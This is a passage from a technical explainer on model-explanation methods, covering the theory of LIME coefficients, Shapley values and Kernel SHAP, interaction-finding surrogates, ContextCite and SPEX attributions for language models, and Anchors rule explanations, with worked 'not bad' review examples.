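The sign of a coefficient can also change with the width ν on real text. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau track the coefficient of the word "came" in one document. It is negative at ν ≈ 0.1 and positive above 0.2, a range that includes the default. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

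### What the coefficients settle on

LIME's coefficients depend partly on which samples it happens to draw. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out the values the coefficients approach as the number of samples grows. With these values, LIME can be tested on models whose correct explanation is obvious. If it explained a linear model incorrectly, there would be little reason to trust it on a neural network.

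Their first analysis assumes that f is linear, with a coefficient a_j for each feature. It also simplifies LIME. The samples come from a bell curve with the same spread for every feature, the kernel uses the actual distance between values instead of counting bins, and the fit has no penalty. In this setting, the surrogate's coefficient for feature j approaches

a_j × (mean of feature j inside the instance's bin − mean of feature j outside it)

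where both means use the kernel weights. The surrogate's coefficient is therefore proportional to the model's own, and a feature with a_j = 0 gets zero.

But the multiplier can differ a great deal between features. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on a model that takes ten features but uses only two, f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂. At a width of 1, the theory gives coefficients of about 11.4 for the first feature, −4.1 for the second and zero for the others, and the experiment matched these values. The model relies equally on the first two features, but a reader of the explanation would think the first mattered almost three times as much.

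At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. This happens because the kernel shifts the weighted samples away from the dataset's mean and towards the instance, and a narrower kernel shifts them further. At one width, their centre can fall on the midpoint of the instance's bin. The mean inside the bin then equals the mean outside it, and the coefficient is zero however strongly the model uses the feature. For example, if a feature follows a standard bell curve, its third quarter runs from 0 to 0.67. The explanation for an instance with the value 0.5 loses this feature at a width of about 0.69, but includes it again when the kernel is wider or narrower.

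The surrogate can also be wrong about the score of the instance itself. Over 100 repetitions with the same linear model, its errors clustered around a nonzero value, as the theory predicts. More samples would not remove this error, because the surrogate describes a whole bin rather than the exact point.

### The default version for tables

The sequel by Garreau and von Luxburg covers the default software and any bounded f, still without a penalty. The limit has the same form as in the two-word review. A feature's coefficient is the weighted average score of the samples in the instance's bin minus that of the samples outside it.

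This corrects one point in the first analysis. When f is linear and the weights are the default ones, the kernel width has no effect on the coefficients. All the bins other than the instance's own receive the same factor, so the width cancels out of the comparison. The coefficient therefore disappeared at a width of 0.53 because of the simplified kernel. In the default version, only the bins can cancel a linear model's coefficient, as happened when Garreau and von Luxburg used five bins instead of four.

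For nonlinear models, the width still affects the coefficients. When Garreau and von Luxburg trained a kernel regressor, a smooth nonlinear model, on a wine dataset and varied the width, the coefficient of one of the first four features changed sign. They also report that every coefficient goes to zero as the width does. Least squares alone cannot produce this, since it would contradict their result that a linear model's coefficients don't depend on the width. The ridge penalty in the software is the more likely cause. Its effect is negligible when thousands of samples have substantial weight, but it dominates the fit when almost none do.

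Their most reassuring result is that features the model doesn't use get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, at any width and for any bounded f. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on a wine-quality model that ignored six of its features. The proof depends on LIME drawing each feature separately. Whether an unused feature matches the instance is then independent of the other features, so the average score is the same either way. Independent sampling also produces unrealistic samples, such as 24-year-olds with doctorates, but methods that restore the correlations between features don't have this guarantee.

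LIME's explanations are also additive. If a model is the sum of two others, each coefficient in its explanation is the sum of the corresponding coefficients in theirs. A random forest averages its trees, so LIME's explanation of the forest is the average of its explanations of the trees. If a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's coefficient depends only on that feature's function.

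### Decision trees

A decision tree cuts the input space into rectangles and gives every point in a rectangle the same score. The explanation of a sum of functions is the sum of their explanations, so a tree can be analysed one rectangle at a time. Garreau and von Luxburg derived the coefficients for a function that is 1 inside one rectangle and 0 outside it. A feature gets a positive coefficient if the instance's bin for that feature lines up with the rectangle, and a negative one if it does not. The coefficients shrink as more features fail to line up, but not as the rectangle gets farther from the instance.

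Suppose the function in the earlier example, which is positive in only one box of a four-by-four grid, equals 1 in that box. At the default kernel width, the formula then gives an instance inside the box a coefficient of 0.32 for each feature. An instance elsewhere in the same column gets 0.23 for the column feature and −0.11 for the row feature, whether it is one row away or three. The kernel does not correct for this difference in distance, because it treats a neighbouring bin and the farthest bin as equally distant. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest a distance that also uses the actual values.

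### Texts

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* derives the corresponding limits for documents. Many text classifiers represent each word by its TF-IDF value, which is high if the word is frequent in the document and rare in the rest of the collection. For a model that is linear in these values, with a coefficient λ_j for word j, the surrogate's coefficient is approximately

1.36 × λ_j × (TF-IDF value of word j)

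The factor is larger than 1 because the software rescales the TF-IDF vector to a fixed length, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest. The derivation assumes an infinite kernel width, but its result also matched 100 runs at the default width on a document with 29 distinct words.

Mardaoui and Garreau also studied small decision trees. One returned 1 if a review contained "food", or if it contained both "about" and "everything". They explained its prediction for a Yelp review with 35 distinct words. All three words had clearly positive coefficients, with the largest for "food", and the other words had coefficients close to zero. For a long text and a very wide kernel, the formulas give about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 each for "about" and "everything".

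"Food" alone is enough for a score of 1, so deleting "about" from this review changes nothing. LIME still gives "about" a coefficient of 0.2 because the word affects the score in samples where "food" is missing. A method that deletes one word at a time would give "about" an importance of zero.

The proofs are little help in deciding how many samples are enough. The number they require for texts contains the factor exp(10/ν²), which is about 10⁶⁹ at the default width. For images, the factor is exp(4/ν²), or about 10²⁸. The theorems therefore do not guarantee the agreement between theory and practice that experiments found with 5,000 samples for texts and 1,000 for images.

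### Images

*What does LIME really see in images?* starts with a simple shape detector, a model that returns 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise. When LIME replaces patches with black, a patch that contains the whole shape gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0. If the shape extends over p patches and the kernel is wide, each of those patches gets about 1/2^(p−1). For two patches, that is about 0.5 each, even if one contains only a sliver of the shape.

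The coefficients fall quickly as the shape covers more patches. With ten patches, each coefficient is about 0.002, which would be hard to tell from sampling noise, so LIME's map would be almost blank even though the detector depends completely on all ten. For a text model that requires ten particular words, each word's coefficient would be larger, about 0.045 in a long text, because LIME samples texts differently. It keeps or removes each image patch with equal probability, so all ten remain together in only one image in 1,024. For texts, it first draws the number of words to delete, and many samples lose only a few, so the ten required words remain together more often.

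For a linear image model, the coefficient of a patch is the sum, over its pixels, of

(model's coefficient for the pixel) × (pixel's value − value that LIME paints in its place)

The kernel width again has no effect. Garreau and Mardaoui checked the formula on a handwritten digit and found that, with a black fill, an all-black patch got a coefficient of zero, as the formula predicts. By default, LIME fills each patch with its mean colour. If a model computes a picture's overall brightness by adding up all the pixels equally, this fill leaves the total unchanged. The formula then implies that LIME gives every patch a coefficient of zero, although the model uses all of them.

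A linear function may approximate a neural network closely enough to use the formula for linear models. The gradient at the photograph is a poor basis for this approximation because it can be nearly zero when the network is confident. Garreau and Mardaoui instead averaged the gradients at 20 points on a straight path between the photograph and its painted-over version. With these averages, the formula gives each patch the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, which are attributions that an existing gradient-based method computes for single pixels.

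They compared the top five patches from this calculation with LIME's top five on 1,000 images for each network. The score is the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either list. Random lists would score about 0.05.

| Network | Layers | Overlap of the top five patches |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 1 | 0.99 |
| Small network | 4 | 0.81 |
| Small network | 8 | 0.75 |
| Small network | 12 | 0.71 |
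| MobileNetV2 | 88 | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | 121 | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | 159 | 0.35 |

The first four networks classified images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the other three classified ordinary photographs. An overlap of 0.35 means that the lists shared between two and three of their five patches on average. The coefficients differed considerably even where the lists agreed, so the theory of linear models predicts LIME's ranking for a large network only roughly. It predicts nothing for random forests, whose scores change in steps. The gradient is zero between the steps, so integrated gradients are zero too, but LIME can still find patches that change the score.

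## Dealing with features that act together

The review "not bad" scored 0.9, while "not" alone scored 0.4, "bad" alone 0.1 and an empty text 0.7. Adding "bad" therefore changed the score by −0.6 without "not" and by +0.5 with it. The difference between these two effects, 1.1, is the interaction between the words.

A linear surrogate has only one coefficient for "bad", so its errors on the four variants must add up to at least 1.1, and LIME's kernel width only changes how they are spread across the variants. With a very narrow kernel, the whole error falls on the empty text, which the surrogate scores at −0.4. With equal weights, the surrogate is off by 0.275 on every variant.

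One way to handle two features that act together is to keep one number per feature and divide their joint effect between them by a fixed rule. Other ways are to add a term for the pair to the surrogate, or to replace the linear surrogate with a more flexible model.

### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing a team's winnings among its players. In an explanation, the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's score for the full input and its score when every feature is missing. Suppose the features join one at a time in random order. Each feature's Shapley value is the change in the score when it joins, averaged over all possible orders:

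φ_i = Σ_S [s! (M − s − 1)! / M!] · [f(S and i) − f(S)]

Here M is the number of features, S runs over every group of features that excludes i, and s is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S join before i.

The two words can be added in only two orders. If "not" is added first, it changes the score from 0.7 to 0.4, a drop of 0.3. If it is added second, it changes the score from 0.1 to 0.9, a rise of 0.8. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. For "bad" the changes are −0.6 and 0.5, which average −0.05. The two values add up to 0.2, the difference between the score with both words (0.9) and the score with neither (0.7).

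Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with all of these properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the attributions and the score for the empty input add up to the model's score for the instance.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the instance gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall.

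LIME's explanation of the review lacks local accuracy, since at a kernel width of 1.20 its surrogate gives the review 0.78 instead of 0.9. It satisfies consistency in this case, because each coefficient is a positively weighted average of the same two changes that the Shapley value averages.

The theorem assumes that an explanation is a sum with one number per feature. It identifies a well-behaved way to divide a joint effect, but it can't show that the effect should be divided. The value of −0.05 for "bad" is the average of two large and opposite effects, and someone who sees only this number will conclude that the word hardly matters.

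Lundberg and Lee also tested whether Shapley values match human judgement. They described a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. Thirty people then divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. Their most common answer agreed much better with the Shapley values, which are 1 for each symptom, than with LIME's coefficients. But the participants had to divide a total, which favoured a method whose attributions add up to that total. The Shapley values also don't show that a second symptom lowers the score by 3. LIME with a very narrow kernel would give each symptom −3. These coefficients correctly describe the effect of removing one symptom, which would raise the score by 3, rather than each symptom's share of the total.

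### Kernel SHAP

An exact calculation of Shapley values needs the model's score for every subset of the features, which means about a million queries for 20 features. Kernel SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the values with the same kind of regression as LIME. It drops the penalty on complexity and gives a sample with s of the M parts present the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

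where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s parts out of M. With ten parts, a sample that keeps one part or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a sample that keeps five has about 0.0014. LIME's kernel favours samples that resemble the instance, whereas this one gives nearly empty samples the same weight as nearly full ones.

At s = 0 and s = M the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. The surrogate must therefore match the model's scores exactly for the empty and the full input. In practice, the software imposes these two conditions as constraints and fits the remaining coefficients.

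For the review, the constraints set the intercept to 0.7 and make the coefficients add up to 0.2. Least squares then fits the two remaining single-word variants, each weighted 1/2, and gives coefficients of 0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad". The surrogate now matches the classifier on the full and empty texts but is off by 0.55 on each single word, so the errors again total 1.1.

LIME with equal weights gives the same two coefficients but a different intercept. The two methods' coefficients agree whenever features interact only in pairs, but can differ when three or more features act together. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that replacing LIME's exponential kernel with the Shapley kernel substantially changes how the explanation divides non-linear effects among the features. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that drawing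 samples in proportion to the Shapley kernel and weighting them equally leads to the same regression as weighting them by that kernel. GLIME applies this sampling approach to LIME's kernel.

The regression also needs fewer queries. Lundberg and Lee explained one decision tree that used all ten of its features and another that used only three of 100, and repeated each estimate 200 times. With the same number of queries, Kernel SHAP came closer to the true Shapley values than a method that samples random orders of the features.

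Garreau and von Luxburg point out that Kernel SHAP also differs from LIME on tabular data because it does not divide columns into bins. Its attribution therefore applies to a feature's actual value rather than to a range.

### What takes the place of a missing feature

The formula for Shapley values uses f(S), the model's score when only the features in S are known. Most models can't process incomplete inputs, so the analyst has to decide how to handle missing features. An early approach retrained the model on every subset of features, which takes a lot of computation and explains a family of models instead of the one in use. Lundberg and Lee keep the model and define f(S) as its average score over inputs that share the known values. This conditional expectation is hard to estimate, so Kernel SHAP usually treats the features as independent and draws the missing values from the whole dataset.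 If the model is also roughly linear, replacing each missing value with the feature's average gives about the same result.

These choices can lead to different explanations. Suppose a bank's model scores applicants by income alone, and in its data each job grade has exactly one income. An applicant scores 0.8, while the average score is 0.5. If the missing values come from the whole dataset, income gets 0.3 and job grade gets 0, because changing the grade never changes the score. Under the conditional definition, knowing the grade reveals the income, so either feature alone raises the expected score to 0.8, and each gets 0.15.

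The first answer is better for finding out which inputs the model uses. But it shares a weakness with LIME's independent sampling, because it queries the model on applicants who combine a high grade with a low income. The second answer avoids such applicants but credits a feature that the model does not use. Haufe and colleagues add that both versions can credit features with no statistical connection to the outcome.

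Text has the same problem. Suppose the software replaces missing words with a placeholder, and a review made only of placeholders scores 0.5, whereas an empty text scored 0.7. If the other three scores stay the same, the Shapley value of "not" rises to 0.35 and that of "bad" rises from −0.05 to 0.05. "Bad" now counts in favour of a positive review, although the model still gives the full review the same score.

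### Adding a term for the pair

A surrogate can represent the interaction directly if it has a coefficient for the product of the two words:

g = 0.7 − 0.3 · not − 0.6 · bad + 1.1 · not · bad

The product is 1 only when both words are present, and this surrogate matches all four scores exactly. Its single-word coefficients now measure the effect of adding each word to an empty text, so a reader who overlooks the last term will think that "not", with a coefficient of −0.3, counts against this review. Splitting the joint term equally between the two words gives their Shapley values, which are −0.3 + 0.55 = 0.25 for "not" and −0.6 + 0.55 = −0.05 for "bad".

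Interactions can also be negative, usually because features duplicate each other. The small decision tree from the section on texts returned 1 for a review with "food", or with both "about" and "everything". As an equation, it is

food + about · everything − food · about · everything

The last term keeps the score from reaching 2 when all three words are present. Splitting every term equally among its words gives "food" a Shapley value of 0.67 and the other two words 0.17 each, close to LIME's 0.7 and 0.2. Unlike these values, the equation shows that "food" is enough by itself, while "about" and "everything" are enough only together.

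The number of possible terms grows quickly. A text with 35 distinct words has 595 pairs and 6,545 groups of three. Extensions of Shapley values such as Faith-Shap estimate a coefficient for every group up to a chosen size. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that such methods become impractical at around 20 features.

### Surrogates that bend

A surrogate can also find curves and interactions by itself. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) proposes HF-LIME, a method for tabular data that builds its surrogate from hinge functions such as max(0, x − t), which is zero up to t and then rises in a straight line. A weighted sum of hinges can bend in several places, and a product of hinges can represent an interaction between features. In Kopper's simulation, where the score rose and then became flat, a single hinge would fit the model on both sides of the bend.

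HF-LIME also samples differently from LIME. It picks a random direction from the instance and then a random distance, with probabilities that follow the kernel, so it does not need to weight the samples afterwards. An earlier method, LEMON, combines this sampling with a linear surrogate, so comparing it with LIME shows mainly the effect of the sampling, and comparing it with HF-LIME shows the effect of the hinges.

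Shrestha and colleagues tested LIME, LEMON and HF-LIME on five datasets (wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver disease), with three classifiers and six kernel widths. They measured the root mean squared error between surrogate and model on 50,000 new points around each instance. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. The test points came from the same kind of neighbourhood that LEMON and HF-LIME trained on, which probably exaggerates their advantage over LIME but not HF-LIME's advantage over LEMON.

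The hinges helped much more with random forests than with neural networks. At LIME's default width, HF-LIME's error for random forests was 27% to 48% lower than LEMON's on every dataset. For neural networks, it was 4% to 26% lower on four datasets but higher on breast cancer, at 0.287 against LEMON's 0.228. LIME's error there was 0.985, which is worse than that of a surrogate that always predicts 0.5, since the scores are probabilities and such a surrogate could be off by at most 0.5.

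### Local trees

A decision tree can also represent the interaction in the review. It splits on whether "not" is present, then on whether "bad" is, which gives four leaves with the scores 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7. But with numerical features, a tree's output changes in steps, so it poorly approximates the many neural networks whose output changes smoothly.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* introduces NDT-LIME, which smooths the steps in a decision tree's predictions. The method first fits an ordinary tree to LIME's weighted samples, then rewrites it as a small neural network with one neuron for each question and one for each leaf. Finally, it replaces each hard yes or no with a gradual transition and adjusts all the questions and leaves together to reduce the weighted error.

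The test used eight datasets and a neural network with four hidden layers as the black box. The table gives the R² of each surrogate on samples around the instances:

| Dataset | Linear | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
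| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

A more flexible surrogate is not always more faithful. The neural tree was best on seven datasets, but the linear surrogate was best on Ames housing and did much better than the ordinary tree on diabetes, probably because the network was close to linear around those instances and a tree has to approximate a slope with steps.

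The neural tree's flexibility also made its explanations somewhat less stable. On the digits data, the similarity between explanations from repeated runs was 0.816 for the neural tree and 0.980 for the linear surrogate, though on four of the other datasets the neural tree scored 0.99 or above. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* describes the variation as a sign of expressive power that may even help uncover a more faithful explanation. But a user who runs the method only once can't tell which of the possible explanations they have.

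A bigger problem is how to read these surrogates. HF-LIME adds up the coefficients of all hinges that involve the same feature or combination of features. A hinge that is zero at the instance counts as much in this sum as one that affects the instance's score, and the sum leaves out where the bends are. The stability scores for NDT-LIME likewise compare lists with one importance value per feature. In both cases, the high fidelity is that of the full surrogate, and a list made from it can lose the interactions that made the surrogate faithful.

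The neural tree can be read, but less easily than an ordinary tree. The experiments used gradual splits that return tanh(u), where u is the distance from a question's threshold, while a hard split would return −1 or 1. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, u is at most 1, so a split returns at most 0.76 before the final adjustment. Every instance then goes partly down both branches, and no single path from root to leaf accounts for its score.

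### Attributing an answer to parts of a prompt

Surrogates also work for language models. If the model sorts texts into categories, the procedure is the same as for any classifier. If it writes an answer, the analyst needs a number to play the role of the class score. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use the probability that the model would produce its original answer from an altered prompt. Their method explains which parts of the supplied documents led to an answer:

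1. Split the documents into sources, usually sentences, and let the model answer the question with all of them.
2. Delete a random subset of the sources, with every subset equally likely.
3. Compute the probability p that the model gives the original answer with only the remaining sources, and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Repeat, and fit a linear model with a Lasso penalty to the log-odds. Each source's coefficient is its attribution.

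ContextCite has no kernel, so a prompt that lacks half of its sources counts as much as one that lacks only one. It uses log-odds because a linear model can return any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The scale also affects which sources seem to interact. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.5 without two of the sources, and each of them multiplies the odds by nine. Adding one raises the probability to 0.9, and adding both raises it only to 0.988. On the probability scale, the second source adds much less than the first, but on the log-odds scale both add the same amount, so there is no interaction.

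In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica using a 98-sentence text. ContextCite explained the answer with only 32 altered prompts, fewer than the coefficients it had to estimate. These were enough because the Lasso sets most coefficients to zero and only two sentences mattered much. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects, so the linear surrogate approximated the model well.

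Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries. They deleted the highest-scoring sources and measured how much less likely the original statement became. They also checked whether the attributions could predict the effect of random deletions. With 32 altered prompts, ContextCite matched or beat attributions from attention weights, gradients, text similarity and the removal of one source at a time. Attention weights came close with Llama but did poorly with Phi. Using more prompts, up to 256, could further improve ContextCite's results.

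A high attribution means that a source led to the answer, not that it supports the answer. If the model makes a false statement because it misread a sentence, ContextCite should identify that sentence, whereas a search for supporting evidence might find nothing.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to single tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Explaining a smaller model instead of the original would reduce the compute needed for queries, but *AttriBoT* (2024) found that this gives less faithful attributions.

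### Finding interactions in long texts

A linear surrogate scores each word separately, so it fails on the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Kang and colleagues found that methods of this kind gave "never" and "fails" a positive score each, although the positive meaning comes from the pair. Their method, SPEX, looks for groups of words that act together in texts of up to about 1,000 words, without testing every possible group.

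SPEX uses a Fourier transform, which writes the model's score as a sum with one term for each group of features. A term's sign depends on whether an odd or even number of the group's features are present. For "not bad", the constant is 0.525, and the other terms have sizes of 0.125 for "not", 0.025 for "bad" and 0.275 for the pair. Each of these three terms accounts for a share of the variation proportional to the square of its size. The pair accounts for 82%, so even the best linear surrogate can reproduce only 18% of the variation.

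A text with n words has 2ⁿ such terms, but most are close to zero. SPEX picks its altered texts so that the terms fall into a few hundred sums, most of which contain at most one large term. It then shifts the pattern of missing words in a planned way and records whether each sum changes sign. The sequence of plus and minus signs works like a message in an error-correcting code, which is used to repair garbled digital transmissions. Decoding it reveals which words belong to the large term. SPEX subtracts that term and repeats the search.

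Kang and colleagues measured R² on 10,000 random deletions per text. The sentiment classifier was a small language model, DistilBERT, and the question-answering tasks used Llama-3.2-3B. The column for pairs gives the results of Faith-Banzhaf, which estimates a coefficient for every pair, where it was feasible:

| Task and number of parts | LIME | Kernel SHAP | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
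| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | −17.31 | – | 0.71 |
| Questions about a paragraph, 512–1,023 words | 0.46 | −0.23 | – | 0.55 |
| Questions across articles, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Questions across articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | −0.31 | – | 0.63 |

Interactions between features matter most in the short prompts whose answers depend on combining facts from several sentences. In very long reviews, LIME reproduces 59% of the variation and SPEX adds only 12 percentage points.

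Kernel SHAP's negative R² values look worse than they are. A negative R² means that a surrogate predicts less accurately than a constant. For "not bad", Kernel SHAP's Shapley values are exactly right, but its R² over the four variants is −0.65 because its surrogate matches the classifier only on the full and the empty text. Kernel SHAP allows the largest errors when about half of the words are missing, and a random deletion removes about that many.

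With the settings used for these results, SPEX needs 27,648 queries to explain a text of 37 to 92 parts and 43,008 for one of 974 to 1,992. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number roughly tenfold at the same fidelity. They had noticed that groups with a large effect usually contain smaller groups that also have a large effect. On two tasks, they took the strongest groups and dropped one feature at a time, and more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the strongest.

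Gradient-boosted trees are good at finding this kind of structure. They are a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX fits them to the model's scores for randomly altered prompts, calculates the trees' Fourier terms exactly, and keeps the largest terms. On four datasets, its R² was about 15% to 25% higher than a linear surrogate's, and it kept improving with more queries after the linear surrogate had stopped. But even the smallest budget in this test comes to 4,096 queries for a 256-word review, compared with ContextCite's 32 queries for 98 sentences.

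The trees have difficulty finding groups of features that affect the score only in combination. If a model returns 1 when exactly one of two words is present, splitting the samples on either word leaves the average score unchanged, so nothing favors that word as the first split. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness on artificial functions built from random groups of five features, whose smaller subsets had no effect of their own.

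The surrogates are also hard to read. ProxySPEX needs about 200 terms to keep its full fidelity on reviews and captioned images, and Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to understand than a list of single features. But interactions can reveal something that such a list misses. Kang and colleagues gave language models a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. In the puzzle's last sentence, pulling it may also cause physical strain because "you haven't yet stretched". Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave many words in the last sentence negative effects and found a strong interaction among the words "you haven't yet", whereas the Shapley values were negative for "pulling" and "lever" but positive for the words around them. When Kang and colleagues deleted the sentence, accuracy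 rose to 20.8%, even though the sentence gave another reason for the correct answer.

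## Rules that are enough to fix the prediction

A list of weights explains one prediction without showing where else the explanation applies. In the review "not bad", the word "not" raises the classifier's positive-sentiment score. Someone who sees that weight may expect "not" to do the same in "not good", where it lowers the score. LIME's weights hold only near the instance they explain, but readers don't see the kernel or the samples, so they can't tell which other inputs count as near.

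An anchor explains a prediction with an if-then rule whose condition defines which inputs the explanation covers. The instance meets the condition, and the model almost always makes the same prediction for other inputs that meet it. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a neural network's prediction for "This movie is not bad" with the rule that a review containing "not" and "bad" is positive. Anyone can check whether a new review contains both words, and if it does not, the rule gives no prediction.

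The same method works for other kinds of data. For a model that judged loans, a credit score of 649 or less was an anchor for the label "bad loan". An anchor for a model predicting whether released prisoners would be rearrested included the conditions "male" and "black", and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that using this model for bail decisions would be unfair. For a system that answered questions about a photograph, the single word "What" was an anchor for the answer "dog". The system gave that answer to almost any question containing the word, even "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

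### Precision and coverage

Like LIME, Anchors queries the model on perturbed samples. Let D be the distribution that produces them, let A(z) be 1 if the sample z satisfies the rule A and 0 otherwise, and let y(z) be the label that the model gives z. Anchors uses only labels, so scores of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same if both lead to "positive". A rule for the instance x has two measures of quality:

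precision(A) = P( y(z) = y(x), given that A(z) = 1 )

coverage(A) = P( A(z) = 1 )

A rule's precision is the share of samples satisfying it that keep the original label. Its coverage is the share of all samples that satisfy it. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* applies rules to language models that answer from retrieved documents. It uses the older names "confidence" and "support" for precision and coverage, measures them on observed inputs, and requires rules without exceptions.

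The two measures pull against each other. Adding a condition usually raises precision, but it can only lower coverage or leave it unchanged. At the extreme, a rule that repeats every feature of the instance has perfect precision and applies to almost nothing else. Anchors therefore sets a threshold τ for precision, usually 0.95, and looks for the most general rule that reaches it:

maximise coverage(A), subject to P( precision(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

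The outer probability is there because the method can only estimate a rule's precision from samples. Setting δ = 0.05 allows a 5% risk that an unrepresentative sample makes a rule look more precise than it is.

### The "not bad" review as a rule

Suppose the classifier calls a review positive when its score is above 0.5, and that sampling keeps each word outside the rule half the time. Of the four variants of "not bad", the full review (0.9) and the empty text (0.7) are positive, while "not" alone (0.4) and "bad" alone (0.1) are negative.

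| Rule | Variants that satisfy it | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rule | All four | 0.5 | 1 |
| "not" | "not bad", "not" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "bad" | "not bad", "bad" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "not" and "bad" | "not bad" | 1 | 0.25 |

Only the last rule passes the threshold, so it is the anchor. It includes "bad", despite that word's Shapley value of −0.05, because the label can change without it. The anchor describes only the inputs it covers, so it doesn't show that a text with neither word is also positive.

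### Searching for the rule

A review with 20 words has about a million possible rules, too many to test. Ribeiro and colleagues build rules up from nothing instead:

1. Start with the empty rule, which every input satisfies.
2. Extend each rule kept so far by one condition that is true of the instance. Drop any extension that covers no more than the best anchor found so far, because further conditions can't raise its coverage.
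3. Estimate the precision of the remaining candidates and keep the ten best.
4. If it is unclear whether one of the ten reaches τ, draw more samples until it is clear. Record a rule that reaches τ if its coverage is the highest yet.
5. Go back to step 2 until no candidates are left, then return the recorded anchor.

Beam search keeps several candidate rules at once. A greedy search, which keeps only the best rule, can't undo an early mistake, and it stops at the first anchor it finds even if another covers more inputs.

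Step 3 uses most of the queries. Testing every candidate equally often would waste samples on rules that are clearly worse than the others. Anchors treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each play is one query, which scores 1 if the sample keeps the label and 0 if it does not.

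The procedure for choosing the next play is KL-LUCB, which Emilie Kaufmann and Shivaram Kalyanakrishnan published in 2013. It keeps a confidence interval for each rule's precision. If a share p of n samples has kept the label, the interval contains every value q for which

n × [ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] ≤ β

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a true rate of q would account for an observed rate of p. The number β sets the confidence level and grows slowly as samples accumulate. With β = 5 and 100 samples, the interval runs from 0.35 to 0.65 for a rule that kept the label half the time, and narrows to 0.85 to 0.99 for one that kept it 95% of the time.

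To find the single best rule, KL-LUCB repeatedly samples the candidate with the highest estimated precision and whichever other candidate has the highest upper confidence limit. It stops when the second candidate's upper limit exceeds the first's lower limit by no more than a tolerance ε. The chosen rule's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's with probability at least 1 − δ. For a beam of ten, KL-LUCB applies the same procedure to the weakest rule inside the beam and the strongest outside it.

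This concentrates the queries on rules whose estimated precisions are close. If β stays at 5 and ε is 0.1, the value in the 2018 experiments, the search can separate a rule with an observed precision of 0.95 from one at 0.5 after about 25 samples each. Two rules tied at 0.5 need about 1,000 samples each before the search can stop comparing them.

### When the first steps are tied

Ties can also make the result worse. In the two-word review, the first step of a greedy search provides no guidance, but the search still finds the right rule because there are no other words to add. In a longer review, it may not find the right rule.

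Suppose the review has 20 words and the label still depends only on "not" and "bad", as before. All 20 single-word rules have precision 0.5. A greedy search that breaks ties at random keeps adding words until it picks one of the two that matter. Adding the other then raises the precision to 1, and the search stops. On average, the final rule has eight words, six of them irrelevant. An eight-word rule covers one sample in 256, while the rule with only "not" and "bad" has the same precision and covers one in four.

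Blanc, Lange and Tan identified this weakness in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021). In the worst case, the greedy rule contains every irrelevant feature. A beam of ten helps in the example because it has a 76% chance of keeping "not" or "bad" after the first round, and if it keeps either word, it finds the pair in the second. If it loses both, every later rule contains at least one irrelevant word. Blanc and colleagues note that similar functions can make beam search fail too.

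Their own algorithm instead adds the feature that most reduces the chance of the label changing under small random disturbances. If each word of the 20-word review has a 10% chance of being redrawn by a coin flip, the label changes 9.5% of the time. Fixing "not" lowers this to 5%, while fixing an irrelevant word leaves it at 9.5%, so the algorithm can tell the two apart at the first step.

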